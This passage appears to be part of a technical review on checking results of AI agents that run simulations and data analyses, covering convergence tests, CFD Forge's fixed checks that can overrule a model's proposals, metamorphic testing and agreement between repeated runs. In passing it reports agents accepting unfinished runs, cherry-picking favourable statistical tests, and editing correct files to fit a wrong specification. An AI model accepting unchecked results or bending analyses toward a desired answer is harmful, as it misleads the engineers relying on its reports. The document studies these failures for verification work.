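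Successive values in a simulation also resemble each other, so 1,000 samples contain less information than 1,000 independent measurements. Scandurra and colleagues calculate an effective number of samples,

N_eff = N / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − j/N) ρⱼ),

where ρⱼ is the correlation between values j steps apart and the sum runs from j = 1 to N − 1. If the correlation is 0.9 between neighbours, 0.81 at two steps and so on, 1,000 samples are worth only about 53 independent ones. The true standard error is then more than four times the naive one. A check that ignores this can declare an average settled far too early.

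Checking whether a simulation has settled also requires choosing a window, meaning how much of the recent output to examine. *Steady state detection for computational fluid dynamics* (2017) notes that no universal rule exists, because a long window delays detection and a short one makes the result noisier. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result*, don't leave the choice to the agent. One of their tasks, an urban wind simulation, specifies six consecutive 60-second windows and 64 measuring points. Average wind speed may drift by at most 5%, and turbulence energy by at most 2%.

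Such a test needs the full time history, which agents do not always provide. In another of the tasks, the agent reported velocities at 52 points but left out the time dimension, although the raw data contained 20 sets of velocities. Across 30 tasks, a basic agent running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash got full marks for well-organised files on 28, but a separate program could credit its numbers on only six. When Qu and colleagues added automatic checks during the work, along with other support, the number of tasks with credited numbers rose to 17.

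NASA's *Convergence Monitoring*, a guide to one of its flow solvers, recommends tracking the quantity the engineer wants, such as drag, to judge convergence. *ICC and GCC*, a set of slides from a workshop on high-lift aerodynamics, also bases its criteria on aerodynamic forces. It warns that meeting these criteria doesn't guarantee convergence and only indicates that more iterations are unlikely to help.

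Molecular simulations need more conditions, because density can look stable while long molecules have hardly moved. *PolyJarvis* (Zhao, Chandrasekhar and Barati Farimani, 2026) describes a system that simulates plastics and tests whether density and energy have stopped drifting, whether there are enough independent samples, and whether the chains in the melt have moved far enough relative to their size. If more simulation could fix a failure, the system extends the run, up to a limit. If a sample still fails an essential test, the system excludes it from the results that depend on that test.

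A simulation can pass these tests even if its physical model is wrong. The system met the researchers' criteria in 13 of 19 graded comparisons with experiments. Its predicted glass transition temperature for one plastic was 112 K too high.

### Three cases from CFD Forge

CFD Forge (Oza and colleagues, October 2026) combines conservation, bounds and settling tests in a fixed list for each type of flow. The list for a nozzle has twenty checks. The list for the stepped channel has seventeen, plus three that test whether pressure, density and temperature rise across the shock. The thresholds are fixed during a run, so neither the language model nor the code can loosen them to make a result pass.

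Besides accept, reject and inconclusive, the code can return "correct and rerun" when the solution is healthy but incomplete, for instance because the flow hasn't settled. The language model reads the evidence and proposes an action from a closed list, such as accepting the result or running longer, and fixed code approves or refuses it. In 19 sessions, the code refused three of the model's 28 recorded proposals. One was the unsupported acceptance in the mesh study described earlier, and the other two were to run longer in ways the rules didn't allow.

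The nozzle shows why agreement with theory isn't enough. It speeds a gas up from below to above the speed of sound, and a one-dimensional theory predicts the conditions at the exit. After 1 millisecond of simulated time, those conditions were within 0.7% of the theory. Three of the twenty checks still failed:

| Check | At 1 ms | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Mass-flow mismatch | 1.35% | 0.1% |
| Drift in monitored quantities | 2.0% | 0.2% |
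| Change in the computed fields | 1.2% | 0.2% |

The code had removed the theoretical values from the evidence it gave the language model, so the close agreement couldn't influence the diagnosis. The model proposed continuing the run, which passed all twenty checks at 6 milliseconds. In another run of the same nozzle, the settled exit pressure differed from the theory by 1.83%. The unsettled flow was therefore closer to the theory than the settled one, and an agent that stopped at the best match would have stopped before the flow settled.

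In the stepped channel, the result could be accepted only if the mass balance included stored mass. The list doesn't require a steady state for this case because the shock was still moving when the run ended, so an accepted result describes the flow at that moment, not its final state.

The third case was turbulent flow past a cube on the floor of a channel. The solver finished without numerical trouble, and the drag drifted by only 0.075% of its mean over the last 20 time units. Pictures of the flow at different times looked almost identical. But the sideways force oscillated with growing strength. Its average size in the second half of those 20 time units was 2.1 times that in the first half, above the limit of 1.25. The check returned "still developing", and the run counted as rejected.

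Oza and colleagues ran the cube outside the agent system and set its limits after they had the data, but any limit below 2.1 would have given the same verdict. The sideways force was only about half a per cent of the drag, so an engineer interested only in drag might find the rejection too strict. That objection is weaker because the oscillation was still growing, and nobody could tell from the record whether the drag would stay the same once the oscillation became large.

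The researchers also gave a language model the same evidence about the cube three times, without the verdict or the limits. The first and third times, it concluded that the flow was still developing. The second time, it blamed a numerical instability, although the solver's record showed no problems.

### Would the language model have noticed?

Oza and colleagues replayed 36 recorded simulation states to find out what the fixed checks contribute. Sixteen came from real runs. Another 18 were copies of an accepted run, each with one diagnostic changed, for example to show that the solver hadn't completed. The last two recreated mistakes in the diagnostics that made healthy runs look faulty.

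The same small, fast model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, judged these states in different arrangements. The totals in the table differ because the researchers queried the model several times per state and a few calls failed.

| Who decides | Right decisions on real states | Planted faults accepted | Right decisions with faulty diagnostics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, no language model | 16 of 16 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 2 |
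| Fixed code, after a proposal from the model | 79 of 79 | 0 of 53 | 0 of 10 |
| Model, shown the check results | 74 of 79 | 0 of 53 | 0 of 10 |
| Model, not shown the check results | 72 of 79 | 50 of 53 | 5 of 10 |

Without the check results, the model couldn't see five of the 18 planted faults, because its evidence didn't include the altered entry. It accepted 12 of the other 13 in all three repeats. It usually reasoned that the run had reached its target time, even when the evidence also showed that the solver hadn't completed. Only an explicit report of a fatal error kept it from accepting a run.

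The comparison favors the fixed checks. CFD Forge's own checks defined the right answer for each state, so the fixed rule and the full system could hardly get it wrong. The model without check results also had different instructions, and all the planted faults came from one type of flow. A stronger model might notice more of the faults. Still, a model doesn't need expertise in fluid mechanics to understand a statement that the solver hadn't completed, so the experiment is good evidence against letting a small model accept results on its own.

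The study is weaker evidence that the code needs the power to overrule the model, because once the model saw the check results, it never proposed accepting a run that had failed a check. The fixed rule did equally well without a model. Oza and colleagues conclude that the model is useful for other work, such as turning a request into a simulation and suggesting corrections. It made mistakes there too, such as a summary that attached seconds, pascals and kelvins to numbers that had no units.

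### When the check is wrong

The last column of the comparison table comes from real mistakes in CFD Forge's checks. OpenFOAM prints a line at start-up saying that it will trap floating-point errors. One check misclassified this line as a fatal error and stopped a healthy run. The language model was instructed to treat the checks as authoritative, so it also proposed stopping. After the researchers corrected the check, the same run passed without being simulated again. Qu and colleagues' system treats this start-up message as normal output.

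The other mistake was in the mass balance check, which treated the stored mass before and after a restart as values from successive time steps. This made a run that only needed more time look as if it had lost or gained mass. The model without access to the faulty check result correctly requested more time. Both mistakes caused false alarms, but a badly written check can just as easily miss an error.

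Even the slab's heat balance is easy to get wrong. On the ten-layer mesh, the first point inside the left face is at 304.5 K. Multiplying the conductivity by the temperature difference and dividing by the spacing gives a heat flow of 20 × 4.5/0.01 = 9,000 W/m². This is the flow in the middle of the first layer, so it omits the 1,000 W/m² generated between there and the face. Using 9,000 W/m² as the flow through each face makes 10% of the slab's heat appear to be missing, even though the temperatures are exact. *Direct Conservative Domain in the Continuous Galerkin Method for Groundwater Models* describes a similar problem in finite element simulations, where flows calculated directly from the solution don't balance over a single element. Other work has shown that they can balance after suitable post-processing.

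A check based on a long-run law can also flag a correct simulation if the run is too short. In the factory study, most false alarms came from checking Little's law, under which the average number of parts in a system equals their arrival rate times the average time they spend there. The short test run ended while many parts were still queued, so the two sides of the equation didn't match.

Zhao and colleagues report that an agent found such a mistake. Their system tests whether a molten plastic has an even density, allowing for the random variation expected if its atoms move independently. In PTFE, the material of non-stick pans, most of the mass moves in bonded groups of one carbon and two fluorine atoms, so the density varies more than the test allows for. Two PTFE runs failed the test. The run without an agent stopped with no explanation. In the other, an agent running on Claude traced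 the failure to the assumption about independent atoms, ended the run and recommended correcting the test.

The diagnosis was right, and both samples passed the corrected test. The agent could not change the test, so the researchers could examine its argument first. This safeguard matters because an agent could argue just as convincingly against a check that works.

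## Does the result change as it should when the input changes?

Most checks against physical laws examine a single run. Another way to test a result is to change the input, run the simulation again and compare the two outputs. For example, an engineer who doesn't know how hot a heated slab should get still knows that doubling the heat source must double the temperature rise.

Software engineers call this check metamorphic testing. Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed it in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998) as a way to use tests that a program has already passed. Testers usually set these aside, but Chen and colleagues assumed that the program still contained a mistake and built new inputs from the old ones to expose it. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route through a network. On a large network, it is hard to tell whether the reported route is the shortest. But if every link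 works in both directions, the shortest return route must have the same length. The shortest distance from the start to any junction on the route, plus the shortest distance from there to the destination, must also equal the total. Another example is a program that solves linear equations. Swapping two of the equations should leave the solution unchanged, but a faulty program may then carry out different steps and give another answer.

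Zheng and colleagues state the idea formally. Let f be the function that the program should compute, and take at least two inputs x₁, …, xₙ. A metamorphic relation is a condition

R(x₁, …, xₙ, f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

that must hold if the program is correct. The tester chooses the first few inputs, called source inputs, and constructs the rest, called follow-up inputs, from them. For the slab, the source input has a heat source q, the follow-up input has 2q, and the condition is that the second rise is twice the first.

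### Seven changes to the slab

Physics supplies many such relations. The table shows seven of them applied to the three faulty slabs and to a fourth fault, in which the program always uses a conductivity of 10 instead of the value in its input.

| Change | What must happen | Source with the wrong sign | Conductivity entered as 10 | Left face insulated | Conductivity fixed at 10 in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
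| Double the heat source | Rise doubles | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Double the thickness | Rise quadruples | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Increase the heat source | No point gets colder | **Flag** | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Mirror the slab | Profile stays the same | Pass | Pass | **Flag** | Pass |
| Warm the right face by 10 K | Mid-plane warms by 5 K | Pass | Pass | **Flag** | Pass |
| Double the conductivity | Rise halves | Pass | Pass | Pass | **Flag** |
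| Convert metres to centimetres | Rise stays the same | Pass | Pass | Pass | **Flag** |

Doubling the heat source changes the three original faulty results from −12.5 to −25 K, from 25 to 50 K and from 50 to 100 K, so all three satisfy the scaling rule. But the result with the wrong sign violates the weaker rule that more heat can't make anything colder.

The test with the warmer face uses superposition. Because the slab's equation is linear, its solution is the sum of a part due to the heat source and a part due to the face temperatures. Warming one face by 10 K therefore adds a temperature rise that increases linearly from 0 K at the other face to 10 K at the warmed one, with 5 K in the middle. In the insulated slab, every point warms by 10 K.

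Mirroring works only if the tester starts from the request. Mirroring the faulty input file would move the insulated face to the right and flip the temperature profile with it, so the two runs would agree despite the error. But the request describes two identical faces, so mirroring leaves it unchanged, and the profile must be symmetric. The faulty slab has 350 K on the left and 300 K on the right, so it fails this check without a second run.

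Doubling the conductivity reveals the error in the program with the fixed value, because the temperature rise stays at 25 K instead of halving. This test does not catch the error in the file where the agent typed 10 instead of 20, because doubling that entry to 20 lowers the rise from 25 to 12.5 K, as the relation requires.

Other relations suit other problems. Rotating a two-dimensional geometry by 90 degrees should rotate the computed field with it, which can reveal a mistake that affects only one direction. Limiting cases can also serve as relations. For example, the rise should approach zero as the slab's conductivity becomes very large.

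The file with a conductivity of 10 passes every test in the table because it correctly simulates a different slab, and the relations being tested hold for every conductivity. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates*, found that similar tests missed errors in a neural network that predicts flow past a cylinder. They multiplied the network's output by constant factors between 1.1 and 4, and none of their three relations flagged the change. They also planted a fault that set the sideways velocity to zero. The relations detected it when it affected up to 99% of the mesh points but not when it affected all of them, because a field with no sideways velocity anywhere is perfectly symmetric.

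### Relations that come with a proof

In some fields, existing theory guarantees that the relations are valid. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) uses such relations to check models that choose the best plan under given limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. A language model turns a written problem into equations and inequalities, and a solver then finds a plan, usually even if those equations and inequalities are wrong.

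Take an invented problem. A firm must deliver 300 pallets. A van carries 10 pallets for $50 a trip, and a truck carries 30 for $120. Trucks are cheaper per pallet, so the best plan is ten truck trips for $1,200. Li and Hai's tests rely on the role that each number plays in the text, such as a requirement, a capacity or a cost. Several relations follow from these roles alone:

- Requiring more pallets can never lower the cost, because every plan that delivers the larger number also delivers the smaller one.
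- If fractional trips are allowed, the lowest cost for 300 pallets can't exceed the average of the lowest costs for 200 and 400. Half of one plan plus half of the other would deliver 300 at that average.
- With no pallets to deliver, the cost must be zero.
- Once a truck trip becomes expensive enough, the cost must equal that of a model without trucks, here $1,500.
- Swapping all the numbers for vans and trucks must leave the lowest cost unchanged.

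Duality theory adds a test that uses the solver's shadow price y, the change in cost per extra unit of a requirement b ($4 per pallet in the example). In a linear minimisation problem, the lowest cost v satisfies v(b′) ≥ v(b) + y(b′ − b) for any other value b′ of the requirement. This inequality holds for every linear model, including a wrong one, so the test can reveal a corrupted solver output but not whether the agent misunderstood the request.

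An earlier method, ReLoop, changes an input number drastically and flags the optimization model if the best value moves by less than 5%. Li and Hai prove that no such threshold can be both useful and free of false alarms. For example, if a firm has far more warehouse space than it needs, even a large cut in space may correctly leave the best value unchanged.

To measure detection, the study created 6,947 faulty models by planting single errors of eleven kinds in 326 correct models. It ran the tests twice. In the first run, the tests could use the structure of the correct model to decide when a relation applied. In the second, they could use only information that would be available for a new problem.

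| Planted error | Detected, correct structure known | Detected, new problem |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises instead of minimises, or the reverse | 100% | 100% |
| Reversed inequality | 73.3% | 49.6% |
| Limit fixed in the code | 60.8% | 37.5% |
| Missing term in the cost or profit | 44.2% | 19.9% |
| Missing constraint | 42.9% | 0% |
| One number ten times too large | 38.8% | 38.5% |
| Whole cost or profit doubled | 0% | 0% |
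| Superfluous constraint | 0% | 0% |

Neither run flagged any of the 326 correct models, whereas the 5% rule flagged 54.9% of them. Over all eleven kinds of error, the detection rate fell from 44.5% to 29.2% when the correct structure was unavailable, as it is for a result without a reference. Missing constraints then go undetected because nothing in the remaining model indicates that one should be there.

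The tests also found errors that comparing with a reference answer would miss. About 24% of the models with one of the eight detectable kinds of error still gave the right optimal value, either by coincidence or because the faulty part didn't affect the result for those numbers. The tests flagged 40.4% of these models.

### Errors that no relation of this kind can detect

Li and Hai proved beforehand that the zeros in the table would occur. Multiplying the objective by a constant doesn't change any comparison between runs. They call this harmless because the best plan stays the same, which is true for someone who wants the plan. But someone who wants the cost would get a wrong number, and most simulations are run to produce a number. An unnecessary constraint goes undetected if it affects none of the tested cases, though it could affect a later one.

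The third proof concerns a single number that is wrong by a constant factor, as in a unit error. No test that varies one number at a time can detect this error, but swapping interchangeable items sometimes can. Suppose the delivery model uses ten times the truck's stated capacity. It gives a cost of $120 and passes the tests on pallets and prices. When the truck and van are swapped, the model multiplies the van's capacity by ten instead and gives $150. The correct model gives $1,200 both times. The slab's wrong conductivity is an error of the same type, but swapping can't detect it because the slab has no interchangeable parts.

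The guarantee against false alarms also requires the roles to be correct. When a language model extracted them from the text, the tests flagged 155 of 562 generated models that had the correct optimal value. Li and Hai used a language model to review all 155, then checked some by hand. About 23% did have a defect. The other 77% were false alarms caused by extraction errors, such as treating a rate per unit as a total requirement. Skipping tests whose assumed role conflicted with how the generated model used the number cut the 155 flags to 13, but it also reduced the share of wrong models detected from 27.6% to 15.9%.

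### Does the conclusion depend on the data?

Agents that analyse data often have no equation to predict how the result should change with the input. A tester can still destroy the pattern in the data, and the conclusion based on it should then disappear. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) used this test in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* on an agent running on GPT-5.2-Codex. The agent received 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, and answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes).

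The researchers shuffled each column of the data independently, which removes any relationship between columns. They also made five changes that should not affect the answer: adding irrelevant columns, replacing the column names with generic labels, shuffling the column names, opening the question with a strong belief that the answer was yes, and opening it with a strong belief that the answer was no. They ran each change 20 times on the real data and 20 times on the shuffled data, for a total of 200 runs per dataset.

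A "yes" conclusion had to pass two checks. The average answer on the real data had to be reliably above 50, and the answers on real and shuffled data had to differ. The second check measures the overlap between the two distributions of answers,

overlap = ∫ min(f_real(x), f_shuffled(x)) dx,

which is 0 if they are completely separate and 1 if they are identical. The researchers set the limit at 0.2.

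Five datasets passed both checks and five failed both. Failing both is not an error, because the agent mostly answered "no" on those datasets. The remaining dataset, about student–teacher ratios in schools, passed the check on its average (55.8) but failed the one on overlap (0.28). A mortgage dataset passed both with a lower average (53.5) and an overlap of 0.10, so the average alone would have made the school result look slightly stronger. A single run could have produced a "yes" on any of the 11 datasets.

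The agent sometimes reported a strong relationship in shuffled data. In the cases Rewolinski and colleagues inspected, it had either misunderstood statistical significance or tried several tests and relied on the most favourable one. Most classifications settled within five runs, but the three closest cases needed many more.

An agent can pass both checks with a wrong analysis, because they test only whether its conclusion depends on the data. For example, an agent that overlooks a confounding variable would pass, because shuffling destroys the misleading relationship too. The study also used only one main agent, and the model may have seen the public datasets in training. In a simulation, the limiting case with the heat source switched off can test the same dependence, because an agent that still reports a hot middle did not get it from the calculation.

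### Who supplies the relations?

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) say in *NOETHER* that the main obstacle to metamorphic testing is finding relations that hold. They propose deriving relations from the mathematical structure of a problem, such as its symmetries, though a specialist still has to describe that structure. Terragni (2026) points out in *From Untestable to Testable* that once someone has worked out a relation, it can be used to check any number of inputs.

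Language models can propose relations quickly, but many of the relations are wrong or don't apply. In *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three models write 3,475 relations for software libraries, checked them by hand, and judged 77.3% applicable. Physical relations may be harder to propose correctly. In the cylinder study, Li and colleagues had language models propose 25 relations, and a panel of other models rejected 13 and deferred six for lack of evidence.

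A relation that is true in general can be false for a particular case. Mirror symmetry, an obvious relation to expect in flow past a cylinder, did not apply to the cylinder study's data because the cylinder sat 7.2 mm off-centre and the mesh was not symmetric. For air flowing around a wing section, the researchers rejected mirror symmetry because the wing met the air at an angle. They also rejected the rule that flow neither spreads out nor converges at any point, because it holds only at constant density and the density in this flow typically varied by a factor of more than two.

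In *Multi-Agent Specification-based Metamorphic Testing of FMU-Based Simulations*, Kulshreshtha, Mughees and colleagues (2026) automated the whole process for a simulation of a ship engine's oil cooler. Agents running on GPT-5.4-mini read the specification, wrote relations and turned them into tests. One relation said that a higher engine load should eventually make the oil and the outgoing cooling water hotter. Over ten sessions, an average of 25.9% of the tests failed, although the researchers took the simulation to be correct and a domain expert had considered the relations meaningful.

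In several of these false alarms, the output first moved in the expected direction and then settled at a different value. The cooler has a controller that returns the oil to a set temperature, so it may be wrong to expect a lasting rise. The researchers also distorted the recorded outputs of passing tests, and the relations flagged 56% of the distortions. That figure measures how well the relations detect odd-looking outputs, not mistakes inside the simulation.

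A false relation can waste an engineer's time, and an agent that trusts it may also change correct code to satisfy it, much as the models in Song and colleagues' experiment edited correct files to match a wrong specification. Li and Hai found a related problem when they chose among eight generated models per problem. On one set of problems, a majority vote picked a model with the right value 43.6% of the time. Filtering the candidates with the 5% rule before the vote reduced this to 29.8%, because the filter discarded correct models.

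### Tolerances and extra runs

Numerical error can also make a correct program violate a valid relation. Doubling the slab's thickness should quadruple the average rise. With ten 1 cm layers, the computed average is 8.25 K. The doubled slab, with twenty such layers, averages 33.25 K, which is 4.03 times as much. A test with a 0.5% tolerance would flag this program. Using ten 2 cm layers for the thicker slab gives a ratio of exactly four, because the relative error is then the same in both runs.

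The tolerance therefore has to be larger than the measurement error. In the cylinder study, even the reference flow did not exactly conserve mass when measured on the coarse mesh, so the researchers postponed that test instead of guessing a limit. But a looser tolerance also lets more faults pass. *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes both false alarms and false accepts at the tolerance boundary.

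How long the extra runs take depends almost entirely on the solver. Li and Hai's full set of tests needs about 25 solutions per model and takes 0.014 seconds. A session with the oil cooler took about 16 minutes, with nearly 11 spent writing and refining relations and less than one running the simulations. If a turbulent flow takes a day to compute, each follow-up run could take another day. Many of the faults that relations detect, such as an insulated face or a fixed conductivity, show up just as clearly on a coarse mesh, so an agent can test for them there before it starts the long run.

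## Does agreement between repeated attempts show that a result is right?

An engineer can also run the agent again from scratch on the same request. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so each attempt can produce different code and a different answer. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) compared six models on a data analysis task and found differences even between attempts with identical settings. If ten attempts at the slab give ten different temperature rises, the engineer knows that at least nine are wrong, even without knowing the right value, but ten identical answers are harder to interpret.

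### Turning spread into a number

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a widely used measure of spread for answers in words. They asked a model the same question ten times and put two answers in the same group if each implied the other, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do. In its simplest form, semantic entropy depends only on the share pᵢ of answers in each group:

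H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. It is 0 if all ten answers fall into one group and ln 10, or 2.30, if all ten differ. Farquhar and colleagues wanted to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, when a wrong answer was compared with a right one, the wrong one had the higher semantic entropy about 79% of the time. The figure was 69% for an entropy based on exact wording. Guessing would identify the wrong answer 50% of the time.

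For simulation results, numerical closeness can replace shared meaning. If eight runs of the slab give 12.5 K and two give 25 K, the entropy is

−0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.50 nats.

The entropy would also be 0.50 nats if eight runs gave 25 K and two gave 12.5 K, so it doesn't show which group is right. If all ten runs misread the conductivity as 10, they all give 25 K and the entropy is zero, as it would be if all ten were correct.

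Averaging the runs would be a mistake because eight results of 12.5 K and two of 25 K average to 15 K, which is wrong for either conductivity.

An occasional error may not appear at all in a small number of runs. If an agent makes a mistake in one run out of five, the mistake will appear at least once in ten runs 89% of the time, but in three runs only 49% of the time. A mistake made in one run out of twenty will appear in ten runs only 40% of the time.

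### The tolerance decides what counts as agreement

Suppose ten runs set up the slab correctly but use different meshes, and each reports the value at its hottest mesh point. Five use ten layers and get 12.5 K, three use nine layers and get 12.35 K, and two use three layers and get 11.1 K.

| Tolerance | Groups | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5, 3 and 2 runs | 1.03 nats |
| 2% | 8 and 2 runs | 0.50 nats |
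| 15% | All 10 runs | 0 |

At the tightest tolerance, an ordinary mesh difference counts as disagreement, while at the loosest, an 11% error goes undetected. Farquhar and colleagues had the same problem when comparing written answers. Their method counted a full date and the year alone as different answers, so it flagged a correct answer.

As with metamorphic relations, the tolerance has to exceed the numerical error, which a mesh study can estimate. Its upper limit is the largest error the engineer can accept. If the numerical error is larger than that, the mesh needs refining before a comparison is worth making.

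The grouping rule also has to be fixed in advance. With a tolerance of 0.5 K, 12.0 agrees with 12.4 and 12.4 agrees with 12.8, but 12.0 doesn't agree with 12.8, so different rules can group the same results differently. Entropy ignores distance, so two stray runs at 13 K count as much as two at 25 K, and an engineer needs to see the values as well as the score. Comparing several outputs helps too, because a run that doubles both the heat source and the conductivity would join the 12.5 K group, but its heat flows would differ from those of the other runs.

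### Separating the agent's variation from the simulation's

The uncertainty reported with a simulation result does not include the chance that the agent entered a wrong value, such as 10 W/(m K) instead of 20 for the slab's conductivity. It can include the known uncertainty in an input. For example, if the conductivity could be anywhere from 19 to 21 W/(m K), the temperature rise lies between 11.9 and 13.2 K. It can also include numerical error from the mesh and, in a turbulent flow, statistical error in the averages.

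To separate these sources, an engineer can run one fixed input file with different plausible inputs, and then run the agent several times with the same inputs. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) used this design in finance. Agents analysed artificial data sets and decided whether returns were predictable, three times for each data set. The variance of a single decision is then the sum of two parts:

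total variance = variance between data sets + average variance between runs on the same data.

In an exploratory analysis, the second part made up 26% of the total for the model Opus, 41% for Sol and 46% for Terra. An error bar based only on the data would have left it out. A smaller model, Qwen3-32B, was much less stable. Its three runs all agreed on 45% of the data sets with no real pattern and on only 15% of those with a weak pattern.

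Repeating the agent's work doesn't sample every source of error, because all the runs may use the same solver, manual and material database. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that examining the model cannot measure uncertainty from its tools and surroundings.

### What repeated runs reveal and miss

When a request has only one right answer, disagreement also sets a lower limit on the error rate. Whenever two runs disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so if two randomly chosen runs disagree with probability d, the error rate is at least d/2. Suppose an agent gives the correct answer, 12.5 K, in 80% of runs and 25 K in the rest. Then d is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, so the lower limit is 16%, compared with an actual error rate of 20%.

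*Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement between generated programs to calculate a lower bound on the probability that a program is wrong. On an average coding task, the method identified about two-thirds of the incorrect programs without false alarms. Simulation outputs are harder to compare because they are approximate.

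Simulation requests also leave choices open. According to *Agentic Scientific Simulation* (2026), different acceptable readings of a request can lead to physically valid but scientifically distinct set-ups. Two different answers may therefore each be right for its own reading. The engineer can still use the disagreement as a sign that the request needs clarifying. For instance, if the slab request left out the conductivity, the engineer could learn from a spread of results that the agent had made up different values in different runs.

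Agreement between repeated attempts rules out little more than random errors. In the Paimon study of atomistic simulations, 99 of the basic agent's 100 lithium scripts misused the same option. Grouping the scripts by how they used that option gives an entropy of only 0.06 nats, which indicates near-total agreement, and a majority vote would have rejected the one correct script.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call such mistakes self-consistent errors. They counted an error as self-consistent if a model's main answer and 15 further samples all gave the same wrong answer. On trivia and science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Semantic entropy was roughly as good as guessing, or worse, at distinguishing self-consistent errors from right answers. This follows almost from the definition,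 since answers that all agree can't have high entropy. The trend with model size matters more, because it means repeated runs catch a smaller share of a larger model's errors.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers collected by 53 students, with 50 samples per question. On graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and its majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and some of the agreement came from the order of the options. Agreement predicted correctness better on competition mathematics, where the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The rank correlations there were 0.31 to 0.59, compared with 0.20 to 0.38 for the science questions.

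A temperature rise is more like the mathematics answers, because two runs are unlikely to arrive at the same wrong number by chance. If they do, the errors probably share a cause.

### Programs written by different people

Engineers faced this question long before language models existed. In multi-version programming, several people or teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the output that most of the programs produce. If each of three programs fails once in a thousand cases and they fail independently, at least two fail on the same case only about three times in a million.

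Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. They gave every student the same function for comparing decimal numbers because rounding differences had made correct programs look faulty in an earlier trial.

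Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates. Eight programs failed at once on two tests. About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different result at limited precision. Others overlooked one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points lie on a line.

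Knight and Leveson blamed the first mistake on a poor understanding of numerical analysis and the second on a poor understanding of geometry, not on the specification. Their programmers were students and the programs were short, which limits how far the result applies to industry. But the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also contained several of the shared faults.

Hatton and Roberts compared much larger programs in 1994. They gave the same seismic data and settings to nine commercial packages that companies had developed separately to search for oil and gas (Hatton 1997, *The T-Experiments*). The packages agreed to about six significant figures after reading the data but to only one at the end. Disagreement grew by about 1% per 4,000 lines of code, according to the abstract of the 1994 paper (reproduced in Wilson 2021, *How Reliable is Scientific Software?*). Results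 from a single package run on different computers had still agreed to about four figures, so hardware could not explain the disagreement between the packages.

The comparison exposed errors even though nobody knew the right output. Several times, Hatton and Roberts reported a discrepancy to a package's developers, who found a fault each time, and correcting it removed the discrepancy. The disagreement was also not random, which Wilson takes to mean that developers had made similar mistakes. Hatton observed that the results fell into distinct groups, which fits this interpretation but doesn't prove it.

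### Do different language models fail independently?

Two runs with error rates p₁ and p₂ are both wrong with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula to study pairs of models. The table applies it to two runs that are each wrong 20% of the time, and assumes the worst case, in which two wrong runs always give the same value.

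| Correlation ρ | Both wrong | Runs disagree | Result right if they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 32% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 16% | 86% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 80% |

With perfectly correlated errors, the second run adds nothing to the 80% that one run offers.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Among 71 models, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. Among 349 models answering questions with more options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% expected from random choice. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong options are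 more plausible than others. In a simulation, a common misconception can likewise lead models to the same wrong result.

Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. The larger Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The two results are compatible because Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues also included those that the second model got right.

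Gorbett and colleagues asked 15 openly available models to judge whether statements were true or false. Up to 37% of the statements that two models both accepted were false. Pairing models from different families helped little. When the researchers read the judgements from the models' internal activity, errors were less correlated in mixed-family pairs than in same-family pairs (a correlation of 0.26 instead of 0.36). However, both models in a mixed-family pair accepted 8.9% of the false statements, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another way of reading the activity, mixed-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

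*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the missile experiment with 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. Forty-eight of the programs passed the 200 initial tests, and 27 of those made no errors on the next million. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

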